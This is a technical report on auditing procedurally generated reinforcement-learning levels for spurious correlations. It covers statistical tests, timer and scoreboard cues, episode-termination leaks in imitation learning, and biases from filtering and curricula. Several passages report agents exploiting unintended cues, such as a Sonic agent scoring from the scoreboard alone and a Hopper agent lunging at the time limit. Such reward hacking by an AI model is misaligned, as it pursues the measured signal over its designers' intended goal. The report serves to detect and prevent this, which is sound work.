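The z-test assumes that the n observations are independent, but time steps within an episode are not. Suppose an auditor records 50 levels of 200 steps each. The left door is red in every level, and the reward is behind it in 29 of them. Counting each level as one observation gives a z of 1.1, which is not significant. Counting each time step gives 10,000 observations and a z of 16 for the same 58 percent, even though the 200 steps from each level only repeat one fact about it.

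Slowly changing signals can appear significantly correlated even when they are unrelated. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes a satirical study in which Guido Meijer found that 70 percent of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten neurons with slowly drifting activity and an unrelated behavior over 200 trials. A standard regression test, which treats the trials as independent, reported a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations. Many game features also drift slowly, such as the agent's distance from the start.

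The right unit of analysis depends on how the data were generated. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment, and *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) likewise treats the grouping of observations as a matter of sampling and experimental design. A generator draws each level as a whole, so the level is the unit for questions about levels, and running several episodes in the same level does not add units. For questions about how training on these levels affects agents in general, the units are separate training runs, and there are usually only a few.

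This mistake is also common in animal research. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed animal studies that treated parents and measured the effects in their offspring. They found that 46 percent of the studies counted dependent observations as independent, and only 22 percent clearly used the right unit.

One remedy is to keep the time steps but compute clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within a level. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends them for language-model tests with several questions about the same passage. It describes them as a sliding scale between counting each cluster as one observation, when its scores are perfectly correlated, and getting the same result as without clustering, when they are uncorrelated.

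A permutation test needs fewer assumptions. The auditor makes a table with one row per level, containing the feature and the outcome, and computes any measure of dependence, such as mutual information. The auditor then shuffles the outcomes among the levels, which breaks any real relationship, and computes the measure again. After B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a value at least as high as the original) / (B + 1)

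With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so a threshold of 0.01 divided by 200 features requires at least 19,999 shuffles. A standard alternative needs far fewer. In each round, the auditor shuffles the outcomes once for all features, recalculates a comparable score for each feature, such as the absolute value of z, and records only the highest. A feature is significant at the 0.01 level if its original score exceeds 99 percent of these maximums. This method corrects for multiple tests without being too strict when many features are correlated with each other.

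The auditor must shuffle whole records when a feature changes during an episode. Harris did this by pairing the neural recording from each session with the behavior from another session, keeping the order of events within each recording. This eliminated the excess false alarms, and it works with as few as five sessions, which can be paired in 120 ways. Game episodes differ in length, so the auditor must also decide how to line up two records. Reducing each episode to one number first is often simpler. The method cannot detect a feature that follows the same course in every episode, because swapping identical records changes nothing.

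Harris's other reliable method suits generators even better. It requires the experimenter to have drawn one of the variables at random from a known distribution, as a generator does with its parameters. The researcher draws many new versions of that variable and checks whether the real one fits the recording better than they do. If a generator chooses the background color independently of everything else, the auditor can redraw the colors thousands of times while keeping the recorded returns fixed.

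### Errors in estimating mutual information

An auditor usually estimates mutual information by putting observed shares in place of the true probabilities. On average, this plug-in estimate is too high. Ince and colleagues explain that a limited sample contains accidental differences between groups, which make one variable look more informative about the other than it is. For variables with r and s possible values, the excess in bits is about

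(r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n ln 2)

as long as every combination of values occurs many times. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the same formula in nats, the unit that results from natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

In the 800 levels of the door example, the excess for door color is a negligible 0.0009 bits. But suppose the mazes also have a decorative tile, unrelated to the reward, in one of 19 columns. Its expected plug-in estimate is 0.016 bits, the same as for the red door. An unrelated feature with 100 values would score about 0.09 bits and rank far above both. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) subtracts a bias correction from each estimate to make such rankings fair.

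The auditor has to bin continuous features such as wall density before using the plug-in estimate, and each additional bin adds to the estimate's upward bias. In an audit of intensive-care records, Drenkow and colleagues used a standard rule to choose the number of bins, and merged or dropped categories with fewer than 100 patients where necessary.

An auditor who only needs to know whether a relationship exists can skip the bias correction. Shuffled tables have the same bias, so a permutation test already allows for it. Ince and colleagues add that many corrections weaken a test by making estimates more variable, although subtracting a fixed amount, as Bâ does, has no such effect. For large samples, the auditor can also avoid the shuffling, because if the variables are independent, 2n times the plug-in estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (r − 1)(s − 1) degrees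 of freedom. For door color in 800 levels, this quantity is 18, the square of the 4.2 from the z-test.

Large values of mutual information pose a different problem. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound that is correct with 99 percent probability, whatever the true distribution. They prove that for N of at least 50, this bound will almost always (with at least 96 percent probability) be no higher than

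2 ln N + 5 nats.

With a million samples, an auditor can certify at most about 47 bits. Certifying 200 bits would take roughly 10²⁹ samples. This limit is related to the birthday paradox, in which a group of only 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday. If N samples contain no repeats, there are probably at least around N² possible values, but the auditor can't tell from the sample whether there are vastly more.

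This limit doesn't matter for a yes-or-no reward, because the reward's entropy caps the mutual information at 1 bit and even 50 samples allow a bound of more than 18 bits. It matters when both variables have high entropy, for example when an auditor wants to measure the mutual information between two whole images. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch et al., 2019) points out that the mutual information between successive video frames grows with the number of objects in the scene. If a level contains 20 stationary objects, each placed independently in one of 1,024 cells, the mutual information between two frames that show every object is 200 bits.

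The mutual information between a whole image and a yes-or-no reward is hard to estimate directly because, in 800 levels, every image will probably be unique. Each image appears to predict its own reward perfectly, so the plug-in estimate equals the full entropy of the reward even if the images contain no information about it. The auditor can instead train a classifier to predict the reward from the image and test it on new levels. The entropy of the reward minus the classifier's average log loss on those levels is, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on the mutual information.

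### Testing whether a third variable explains a correlation

In the torch example, the auditor needs to test whether torches and success are still related among mazes of the same size, which is a test of conditional independence. This is easy with two sizes, because the auditor can shuffle the outcomes separately within the large and small mazes. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this a local permutation test. The same procedure would work for CoinRun's three difficulties.

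If the third variable is continuous, such as wall density, no two levels have exactly the same value, so there is no group to shuffle within. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that this limits every possible test. If a test raises a false alarm at most 1 percent of the time in every case where the two features are independent given the third variable, it also detects a real relationship at most 1 percent of the time, whatever the relationship and however large the sample. Roughly speaking, this is because torches and success could each depend on density in an extremely jagged way, and no finite sample can rule this out as the explanation for a pattern. Tests of ordinary independence don't have this problem, because shuffling controls their false alarm rate.

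An auditor therefore has to assume something about the data, commonly that levels with similar wall densities behave similarly. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, sort the observations by the third variable, put neighbors into small groups and shuffle within each group. They prove that even with groups of two, the test loses only a limited amount of power if the relationships change smoothly. Shah and Peters instead regress each feature on the third variable and check whether the errors are correlated. Their method keeps false alarms under control if both regressions are accurate enough, but it measures covariance, so it can miss a U-shaped relationship.

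An auditor can test whether a feature is correlated with reward after controlling for a third variable if the feature's distribution given that variable is known, and a generator's code can supply this distribution. Suppose the code adds a torch with a probability of 0.2 plus 0.6 times the wall density. The auditor can redraw the torches for every recorded level with that probability, then compare their correlation with reward to the original correlation. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that shuffles the existing values instead, with shuffles that better fit the known distribution chosen more often. If the generator accepts wall density as an input, the auditor can also generate new levels that all have the same density. These methods are established in statistics, but using a generator's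 code to supply the distribution is a suggestion, not standard auditing practice.

The code doesn't help in this way with variables that depend on the agent's actions, such as its position or the number of steps it has taken. Their distribution depends on the policy as well as the generator, and the auditor can't hold them fixed without interfering with the agent's behavior, so the auditor has to rely on assumptions about smoothness instead.

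## Episode length, timers and other signs of progress

Episode length is easy to record and often correlates strongly with return. The generator fixes features such as the position of a coin or the color of a door before the agent's first move, but episode length depends on both the level and the policy, so two agents can produce opposite correlations on the same levels. The same is true of anything that tracks progress through an episode, such as an on-screen clock, a running score or scrolling scenery.

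### Why the sign varies

In MountainCar, a standard test problem, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so shorter episodes are better. In CartPole, the agent earns a reward for every step until a pole falls over, so longer episodes are better. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) reduces this contrast to an environment with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode early. It gains 1 point per step in the version called EarlyTerm+ and loses 1 point per step in EarlyTerm−. A feature that delayed the end of the episode would correlate positively with return in the first version and negatively in the second.

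Many games, including CoinRun, mix the two cases. Suppose a CoinRun agent succeeds in 80 percent of levels, always in 100 steps. When it dies, it does so at step 50, and when it gets stuck, the episode runs to the original limit of 1,000 steps. If all its failures are deaths, the Pearson correlation between episode length and return is 1. If it gets stuck every time it fails, the correlation is −1. With 18 deaths for every stuck episode, the correlation is exactly 0, although an auditor could still tell from the length how each episode ended. An auditor therefore needs to record how each episode ended as well as its length.

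### Controlling for episode length

An auditor who holds episode length constant because it correlates with so much else can hide a real correlation or create a false one, since length is partly a result of success. Maze size was the right thing to hold constant in the torch example because the generator chose it before the agent moved.

Adjusting for episode length can hide a feature's correlation with reward. Suppose a generator puts the exit closer to the start in mazes with a red floor, and the agent always reaches the exit. Because of discounting, the agent's return depends only on the number of steps, so red floors correlate with return. But all episodes of the same length have the same return, so the correlation vanishes once the auditor adjusts for length, and the red floor looks harmless.

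As an example of the opposite error, suppose half of all levels contain mud, which doubles the length of any episode. The agent solves half of the levels with mud and half of those without it, and its failures take twice as long as its successes.

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| No mud | 50 steps | 100 steps |
| Mud | 100 steps | 200 steps |

Mud and success are independent, so their mutual information is 0. But among the episodes that last 100 steps, the agent succeeds in every muddy level and fails in every dry one. These 100-step episodes are half of all episodes, so the conditional mutual information given length is 0.5 bits.

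Two common ways of tidying data have similar effects. If the auditor divides each return by episode length, a success worth 10 points becomes 0.2 points per step in dry levels and 0.1 in muddy ones. If the auditor discards episodes that reach the game's limit of, say, 150 steps, all failures in mud disappear from the data, and the agent seems to solve every muddy level but only half of the dry ones.

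The length of the shortest path to the exit is a safer control than episode length, because it depends only on the level. Statisticians generally advise against adjusting for a variable that the outcome affects. Applying that advice to episode length in a generator audit is this report's inference, not an established procedure.

### When the clock is part of the task

A correlation between time and reward can also be legitimate. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2017) distinguishes tasks that really have a time limit from tasks where the limit only makes training more convenient, and argues that in the first case the agent should be able to see how much time remains. In one example, the agent can stay in one state for no reward or jump to a second state for 1 point, but it then loses a point for every further step there. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, but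 an agent can't learn to do this if it doesn't know how much time is left.

In Hopper, a simulation of a one-legged robot, an agent that knew the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain extra distance. This is the right behavior if the goal is to travel as far as possible within the time limit. It is a failure if the designer wants a robot that keeps hopping, because the robot would fall if the simulation continued. For tasks of the second kind, Pardo and colleagues make the learning algorithm treat a time-out as an interruption and add an estimate of the reward that would have followed. An agent trained this way on episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

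How training handles time limits can change which goal an agent pursues. In a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20, episodes lasted three steps. An agent that treated time-outs as real endings always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to get there. When time-outs were no longer treated as endings, it learned to head for the more valuable goal. An auditor who saw only the first agent might wrongly blame the generator's placement of the goals.

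*Handling Time Limits*, in the documentation for the reinforcement learning library Gymnasium, also distinguishes a terminal state from the last state before a forced stop, when the episode could have continued. An auditor's table should record the two kinds of ending separately, and the statement of the intended goal should specify whether the time limit is part of the task.

### An agent that saw only the scoreboard

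A clock can be a useful cue even if the designer didn't intend it to be one. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark based on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, with 47 training levels and 11 test levels, all made by human game designers rather than a generator. The agent earns points in proportion to its horizontal progress, up to 9,000 for reaching the end of a level, plus a bonus of up to 1,000 for speed.

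In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on the 47 levels until it reached 5,000 points. Their saliency maps, which are like the importance maps in the Pong study, highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen and background objects such as clouds. Both are signs of progress, because the timer advances as the character runs and the scenery moves backward as the character moves forward. The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it also reached 5,000 points.

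This is possible because Sonic's levels are almost deterministic. Every episode in a level starts from the same saved state, so the time indicates roughly where the character is and which move has worked there before. Nichol and colleagues delayed a quarter of all actions by one frame to discourage scripted solutions, but one of their own baselines still did well without using the screen image. It tried sequences of button presses and increasingly repeated the best ones. Over a million steps on each test level, it averaged 1,904 points per episode, including its early attempts. PPO, a standard learning algorithm that did use the screen image, averaged 1,489.

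The scoreboard experiment is a partial-input test, in which researchers train an agent or predictor on a suspect feature alone. The method is well established for language data. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes classifiers that receive only the second sentence of each pair in SNLI. Their task is to predict whether it follows from the first sentence, which is withheld. They still beat chance on new pairs, so the second sentence must contain clues to the label.

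Training an agent on a suspect feature adds two things to a table of correlations. It measures the feature's value in points, which are easier to interpret than hundredths of a bit. It can also detect uses of the feature that help only after many steps or in combination with the agent's other moves, because the agent has the whole episode to exploit it. The time-step comparison largely missed "agent moves right" in CoinRun because moving right helps in this way.

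For a generator, the auditor should measure the agent's score on levels it has not seen. The scoreboard agent could practice on the same 47 levels, so its 5,000 points may partly reflect memorized routes. When every episode has a new level, the score shows how much reward an agent can earn from the feature across the generator's whole range. The auditor can also reverse the test and hide only the intended cue. If an agent that trains on CoinRun with an invisible coin earns nearly full reward, the levels don't require it to look for the coin.

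### What partial-input tests cannot show

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a successful partial-input test shows that a cue exists, but not that an agent with the full image uses it. The test also doesn't identify the cue precisely, a limit that *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) notes for language data. For example, Sonic's scoreboard shows the score, ring count and time, and the agent could have used any of them.

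Even if a test fails to predict reward from part of the input, the levels may still contain features that predict it in combination. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a version of SNLI with a code word in each sentence of a pair. The two words identify the label only when combined, so a model that sees both sentences can get every answer right without understanding them.

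Song and colleagues also tested agents that see the whole screen. When they blacked out the scoreboard during training, average scores on the test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between training runs was 40 points, so the improvement is probably real, which suggests that the ordinary agents relied somewhat on the scoreboard. But the new scores were only about a quarter of the 5,000 points the agents reached in training. Either the scoreboard caused little of the poor performance on new levels, or the agents trained without it relied on other cues instead, such as the clouds.

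The saliency maps are weaker evidence. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested such maps on Amidar, a game similar to *Pac-Man*, and found that they often marked the displayed score as strongly as the agent's own character. They then changed the score while a trained agent played, for example by freezing it, replacing it with random numbers or making it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, typically because it died early, but the score's saliency hardly changed. So the agent was sensitive to the score, but the maps could not show which changes would harm it. They also surveyed 11 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps, only three of which had additional or more direct experimental support.

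A more direct way to test whether an agent uses a cue is to change only that cue and leave the task alone. *Auditing Failure Attribution* applies this idea to language models that try to identify the step where another AI agent's run went wrong. The researchers move a cue within the record of the run but leave the error in place, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue.

In that task, too, a step's position in the episode can reveal the answer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines rules that use only that position. In many of the benchmarks' failed runs, the labeled step is where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step is usually right. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1 percent of failures. On those failures alone, the best position-only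 rule did little better than chance.

### Score displays and reward models

Some training methods replace the reward function with a reward model, a second network trained to predict reward from human judgments or other examples. A score on the screen could let this network predict reward without learning anything about the game. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) therefore covered the score in all seven Atari games it used, as well as the count of enemy ships in one game and the speedometer in another.

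Three years later, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) showed that the concern was justified in Seaquest, a submarine game, but not in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The researchers trained small reward models on recordings of expert play with the true rewards as labels, then blurred parts of the image to see which ones affected the predictions. The ball's position mattered most in Breakout, and the score display mattered most in Seaquest. When the researchers removed the score display, the Breakout model's predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest model's became much noisier.

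The difference comes from a one-step delay. Seaquest updates its score at the same step as the reward, so the model only has to detect that the digits have changed. In Breakout the digits change one step later, too late for the model to use them to predict that reward. The delay also affects audits. In a table with one row per time step, "the digits have just changed" would predict the Seaquest reward perfectly, but in Breakout it would match the reward in the previous row. An auditor who compares features only with the reward at the same step would miss the relationship in Breakout, so the comparison should include neighboring steps.

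The noisier predictions lowered agents' scores less than might be expected. Agents trained on the Seaquest reward model's predictions earned 712 points with the score on the screen and 540 without it. Agents trained on the true reward also earned less without the display, 934 points instead of 1,746, so the faulty reward model may not explain the drop from 712 to 540.

### How the end of an episode reveals the reward

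The rule that ends an episode can also leak information about the reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out that an agent can get a high score in Breakout if its only reward is 1 point for every step it stays alive, because it has to keep hitting the ball to survive and the ball breaks the bricks. They therefore removed the end-of-episode signal to study agents driven purely by curiosity.

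The leak is especially misleading in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's recorded behavior instead of from a reward. In GAIL, a discriminator network estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward when D is higher. Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. GAIL implicitly assigns zero reward after an episode ends, so the first formula favors long episodes and the second favors short ones, whatever the expert did.

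Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, demonstrate the problem with a task in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and only then to the goal. An ideal discriminator gives a D of 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, which makes up half of each agent's moves. It gives 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. With natural logarithms and γ = 0.99, the first formula yields

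expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78

detour: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 ≈ 2.44

The agent therefore gets more reward for taking the detour than for copying the expert. The same bias helps in Hopper, where staying upright is part of the task. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that always output 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step. Without demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score.

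Such biases can make one program look better than another for the wrong reason. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL on their three-state environment. Two matched the expert when every step earned a point but did worse than random when every step lost one. The third succeeded only when steps lost points. A benchmark with only one of these kinds of task would have ranked the three implementations by their bias.

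Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by also learning a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode. In robot-arm tasks where speed mattered, their agent learned to imitate human demonstrations, while an agent with the uncorrected positive reward failed completely. But according to the documentation of `imitation`, a software library for these methods, the correction only lets all algorithms exploit the leak equally, rather than closing it. In MountainCar and CartPole, a reward-learning algorithm only needs to learn whether the reward per step is positive or negative.

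The usual remedy is to make all episodes the same length. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, simulated robots that fell over received a penalty instead of a new episode. The Atari games still restarted after a loss, but the agent received no signal that an episode had ended. *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) presents versions of common test environments without informative episode endings or visible scores. By default, the imitation library stops with an error if a user tries to train certain algorithms, including GAIL, on episodes of varying length. Its documentation allows exceptions where the ending reveals little about the task, such as when a robot must solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends if it falls over.

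Agents in fixed-length episodes waste time in situations where their actions no longer matter. Fixing the length also doesn't remove timers, scores or moving backgrounds, so an auditor still has to check those separately.

An auditor can measure how much a termination rule reveals about the true reward by training one agent with a reward of 1 for every step and another with −1, then scoring both on the true reward. This is a partial-input test in which the only useful information is when the episode ends. It follows from the experiments above but is not a standard audit step. In the original CoinRun, both agents should do badly. The first would avoid both the coin and the monsters until the time limit, and the second would often jump into a chasm as the quickest way to end the episode.

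## Correlations created by level filtering and curricula

Even if a generator draws two parameters independently, they can be correlated in the levels the agent trains on. Many generators discard some of the levels they build, and many training programs replay some levels more often than others. These steps come after the random draws, so an auditor who reads only the lines that set the parameters will miss them.

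Even a generator's developers can overlook biases in its output. In *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator*, Smith and Whitehead (2010) measured 10,000 levels from Launchpad, their own generator for platform games. The levels were clearly biased toward platforms in a straight line. They attributed this to a rule they had added late in development, which slightly raised the chance of reusing a component, such as a jump to a higher platform, each time the program used it. Several upward jumps in a row form a straight slope. They wrote that they would never have noticed the effect without measuring the levels.

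### Discarding unsolvable levels

A random maze may have no open path to the goal, so generators often check each maze for a path and start again if there is none. Suppose a generator assigns dense walls and a distant goal independently, each with probability 1/2. All mazes with at most one of these features pass the check, but 60 percent of those with both fail.

Of every 100 mazes drawn, 25 have both dense walls and a distant goal. Only 10 of these pass the filter, while the other 75 mazes all pass. The generator therefore accepts 35 mazes with dense walls, of which 10 have a distant goal, a probability of 0.29. Among the 50 accepted mazes with sparse walls, the probability is 0.50. The two features have a Pearson correlation of −0.21 in the accepted mazes, although the code draws them independently.

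This is Berkson's paradox, in which two independent causes of an outcome become correlated in a sample selected by that outcome. It also explains why the earlier auditor, who looked only at failed levels, found that those with few saws tended to have wide gaps. That auditor could remove the correlation by including the other levels. But when the generator selects the levels, the agent never encounters the discarded ones, so the correlation is a real property of its training data. The goal is nearby in 71 percent of accepted mazes with dense walls, so an agent can save steps by searching nearby first.

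Filters can discard most of what a generator draws. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) paired random grid worlds with random instructions, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. Only 2.7 percent of the pairs were solvable, because an instruction might, for example, require a red door in a level without doors. When instructions could mention only objects in the level, 83.4 percent were solvable. Some of the remaining pairs were unsolvable because a key was out of reach.

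If a generator kept only solvable pairs of levels and instructions, an agent told to open a red door would always be in a level that has one. That correlation is harmless, because the instruction makes no sense otherwise. But a long instruction is more likely to be unsolvable than a short one, especially in a level with few objects. The filter would therefore probably also create an unintended correlation between instruction length and the number of objects.

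Some filters depend on the agent as well as the level. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) adds a newly generated maze to its training levels only if the current agent solves it at least once in trial episodes. This excludes unsolvable mazes and solvable ones that are still too hard for the agent, so the correlations the filter creates can change as the agent improves.

A generator that doesn't discard levels can still produce the correlation. Cooper and Bazzaz describe a method that treats solvability as a constraint while it builds the level. If few layouts with dense walls and a distant goal satisfy the constraint, such levels can still be underrepresented. The maze generator in *DRED* instead repairs levels by keeping the largest connected region and blocking off every open tile outside it. This raises obstacle density most in badly fragmented mazes, so density may become correlated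 with whatever caused the fragmentation.

### Why more levels do not remove the bias

Gardner and colleagues derived how strong such a correlation becomes. They modeled people who write or collect sentences for a dataset, but the derivation applies directly to the mazes. Let f be the probability that a newly drawn maze has dense walls. Half of these mazes have a nearby goal and half a distant one. If a maze has dense walls and a distant goal, the generator rejects it with probability r and starts again.

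Let a be the probability that the maze it finally accepts has dense walls and a nearby goal. The first draw produces such a maze with probability f/2. With probability fr/2, the generator rejects the first draw, and its chances are then the same as at the start. So

a = f/2 + (fr/2)a, which gives a = f / (2 − fr).

Let b be the probability that the accepted maze has dense walls, wherever the goal is. By the same reasoning,

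b = f/2 + (1 − r)f/2 + (fr/2)b, which gives b = f(2 − r) / (2 − fr).

The share of accepted mazes with dense walls that have a nearby goal is a/b, or

1 / (2 − r).

This is 0.5 when the generator rejects nothing, 0.71 when r is 0.6, and 1 when it rejects every maze with both features. The frequency f cancels out, so the bias is equally strong for rare and common features.

Accepting more mazes does not bring the expected share with dense walls closer to 50 percent either. Among n accepted mazes, the observed share with dense walls varies around 1/(2 − r) with a standard deviation of √(1 − r) / ((2 − r)√n). When r is 0.6, the expected share is 71 percent, and the standard deviation is 4.5 percentage points for 100 mazes and 0.45 for 10,000.

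Gardner and colleagues use rejection to approximate the results of human bias, such as a shortage of negative movie reviews containing the word "amazing", without claiming that people really compose a sentence and then reject it. A generator actually runs a rejection loop, so the formula is exact if r is the same for all mazes with both features. The auditor can also measure r by counting rejected levels, which is impossible for sentences that nobody wrote down.

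Gardner and colleagues argue that employing more annotators for language data averages out personal biases but not shared ones, such as those caused by the wording of the instructions. Running a generator with more seeds is like asking the same annotator for more sentences, so it doesn't average out the generator's biases. Even switching to another generator may not help, because dense walls make distant goals harder to reach in any maze.

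The assumption that no single word should predict the label, which makes every such correlation a flaw, does not carry over to environment generators. A maze generator's independent draws include mazes that nobody can solve, so the distribution before filtering is not necessarily the one the designer wants. The designer has to decide whether wall density should predict the distance to the goal.

If wall density and goal distance should be independent, the simplest repair is to draw both once and redraw only the layout when a maze fails the solvability check. This keeps them independent as long as every combination has some solvable layouts. The check still selects among layouts, so accepted mazes with dense walls and distant goals might, for example, have unusually straight corridors.

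The designer could also discard 60 percent of the accepted mazes that have both dense walls and a nearby goal. This restores independence, but it removes 18 percent of all accepted mazes and lowers the share with dense walls from 41 to 29 percent. If r is close to 1, the same approach removes almost every maze with dense walls. Gardner and colleagues warn that filtering SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, could similarly remove the word "nobody" almost entirely.

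Editing existing examples is a third option. Gardner and colleagues prove, under strong independence assumptions, that edits remove the bias if they change the label half of the time. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits changed the answer about 43 percent of the time for the median word, and almost no significant artifacts remained. In a set of movie reviews, edits always reversed the label and did not noticeably reduce the artifacts. A designer could likewise move the goal in half of the accepted mazes, but the edited mazes would have to pass the solvability check again, which could bring the correlation back.

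### Curricula that replay levels

An adaptive curriculum is a program that chooses training levels according to the agent's progress. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, studies several methods based on prioritized level replay. The program keeps a list of past levels, each with a score that estimates how much the agent can still learn from it. Before an episode, it either draws a new level or replays an old one. It chooses the old one with probability

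P = (1 − ρ)P_S + ρP_C.

P_S is higher for levels with higher scores, and P_C is higher for levels that the agent hasn't played recently. In Jiang's grid-world experiments, ρ was 0.3, and P_S was inversely proportional to the tenth power of a level's rank. The top-ranked level therefore received about 70 percent of replays until its score dropped.

The score is often an estimate of regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's current return. An unsolvable level has zero regret, because no agent could do better there. A curriculum based on regret therefore filters out unsolvable levels without explicitly checking whether levels can be solved. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues used such a curriculum on their randomly drawn pairs, the share of solvable pairs on the replay list grew to nearly 100 percent.

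Replay can also reverse a correlation that the generator created. Suppose an agent trains on the mazes described above and has mastered all except those with dense walls and a distant goal. Half of its episodes use new mazes, and the other half replay mazes it still fails.

| Maze | Drawn | Accepted | Played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense walls, distant goal | 25% | 12% | 56% |
| Dense walls, nearby goal | 25% | 29% | 15% |
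| Sparse walls, distant goal | 25% | 29% | 15% |
| Sparse walls, nearby goal | 25% | 29% | 15% |
| Correlation | 0 | −0.21 | 0.29 |

An auditor who read the code would expect no correlation, and one who sampled the generator's output before training would find a negative one, but the correlation in the levels the agent trained on would be positive. Once the agent mastered the difficult mazes, the curriculum would move on to others and the correlation would change again. An audit before training can't detect this because the order of levels has not been determined yet. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) notes that an agent's experience already shifts as its policy changes, and that adaptive environment design also shifts the levels.

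### Curriculum-induced covariate shift

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this mismatch between the levels in training and the levels the agent will meet later "curriculum-induced covariate shift". They examine when it changes which policy is best. After the agent has observed a history τ, the value of continuing with policy π is proportional to

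Σ P(θ) P(τ | θ) V(π | τ, θ),

where the sum covers all levels θ. P(θ) is how often the level occurs, P(τ | θ) is how likely the history is in that level, and V is the expected return from that point on. A curriculum changes only P(θ). If the history is possible in just one level, the sum has one term, and changing P(θ) does not affect which policy is best. The shift therefore matters when the agent can't tell which of several levels it is in. Jiang and colleagues call the unknown properties aleatoric parameters. Their argument also requires that the curriculum never completely excludes a level that can occur in later use.

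One experiment used a game in which the agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors, and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only the correct fruit earns a reward, and nothing in the level reveals which one it is. The apple is correct in 70 percent of levels and earns 3 points, while the banana is correct in the other 30 percent and earns 10. Always choosing the apple therefore earns 2.1 points on average, and always choosing the banana earns 3. But if a curriculum raised the share of apple levels above 77 percent, the apple would become the better choice.

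An ordinary regret-based curriculum made the share of apple levels swing widely. When an agent settles on bananas, it has regret only in the apple levels, so the curriculum replays those until the agent comes to prefer apples, and then the process reverses. After 200 million steps, these agents scored worst. Agents trained on random levels reached only about 1 point, because they struggled to get through the rooms. The best agents trained with a curriculum that could vary the number of rooms but had to keep the share of apple levels at 70 percent. They learned to choose the banana whenever they reached the end.

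Fixing the hidden parameter in this way also stops the curriculum from giving extra practice in rare conditions. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed SAMPLR, which lets the curriculum choose any level but corrects what the agent learns from it. They tested it in a driving game where black ice, invisible to the agent, removes all grip from some tiles of the track. The share of icy tiles varies between tracks and averages about 6 percent.

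At each step, SAMPLR copies the car's exact state into a second simulator and redraws the ice on all tiles the car has not yet visited. It uses the probability of ice that follows from the true distribution and the ice encountered so far. For example, if 5 of the first 20 tiles were icy, the expected share of icy tiles among the rest is 17 percent. SAMPLR then applies the agent's action in the second simulator and trains the agent on the resulting reward and next state. The curriculum can therefore select a very icy track without training the agent to predict more ice than its experience on that track justifies.

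The researchers tested the agents on copies of Formula 1 tracks with different amounts of ice. The table gives average returns over 10 training runs.

| Training method | Usual amount of ice | 40% icy tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 581 | 95 |
| Ordinary curriculum | 543 | 43 |
| Curriculum with the ice distribution fixed | 618 | 75 |
| SAMPLR | 616 | 195 |

SAMPLR matched the best method under usual conditions and did much better on very icy tracks. It requires knowledge of the true distribution and a simulator that can be reset to any state, both of which are often available for generated levels. However, it corrects only for hidden parameters and does not remove correlations between features the agent can see.

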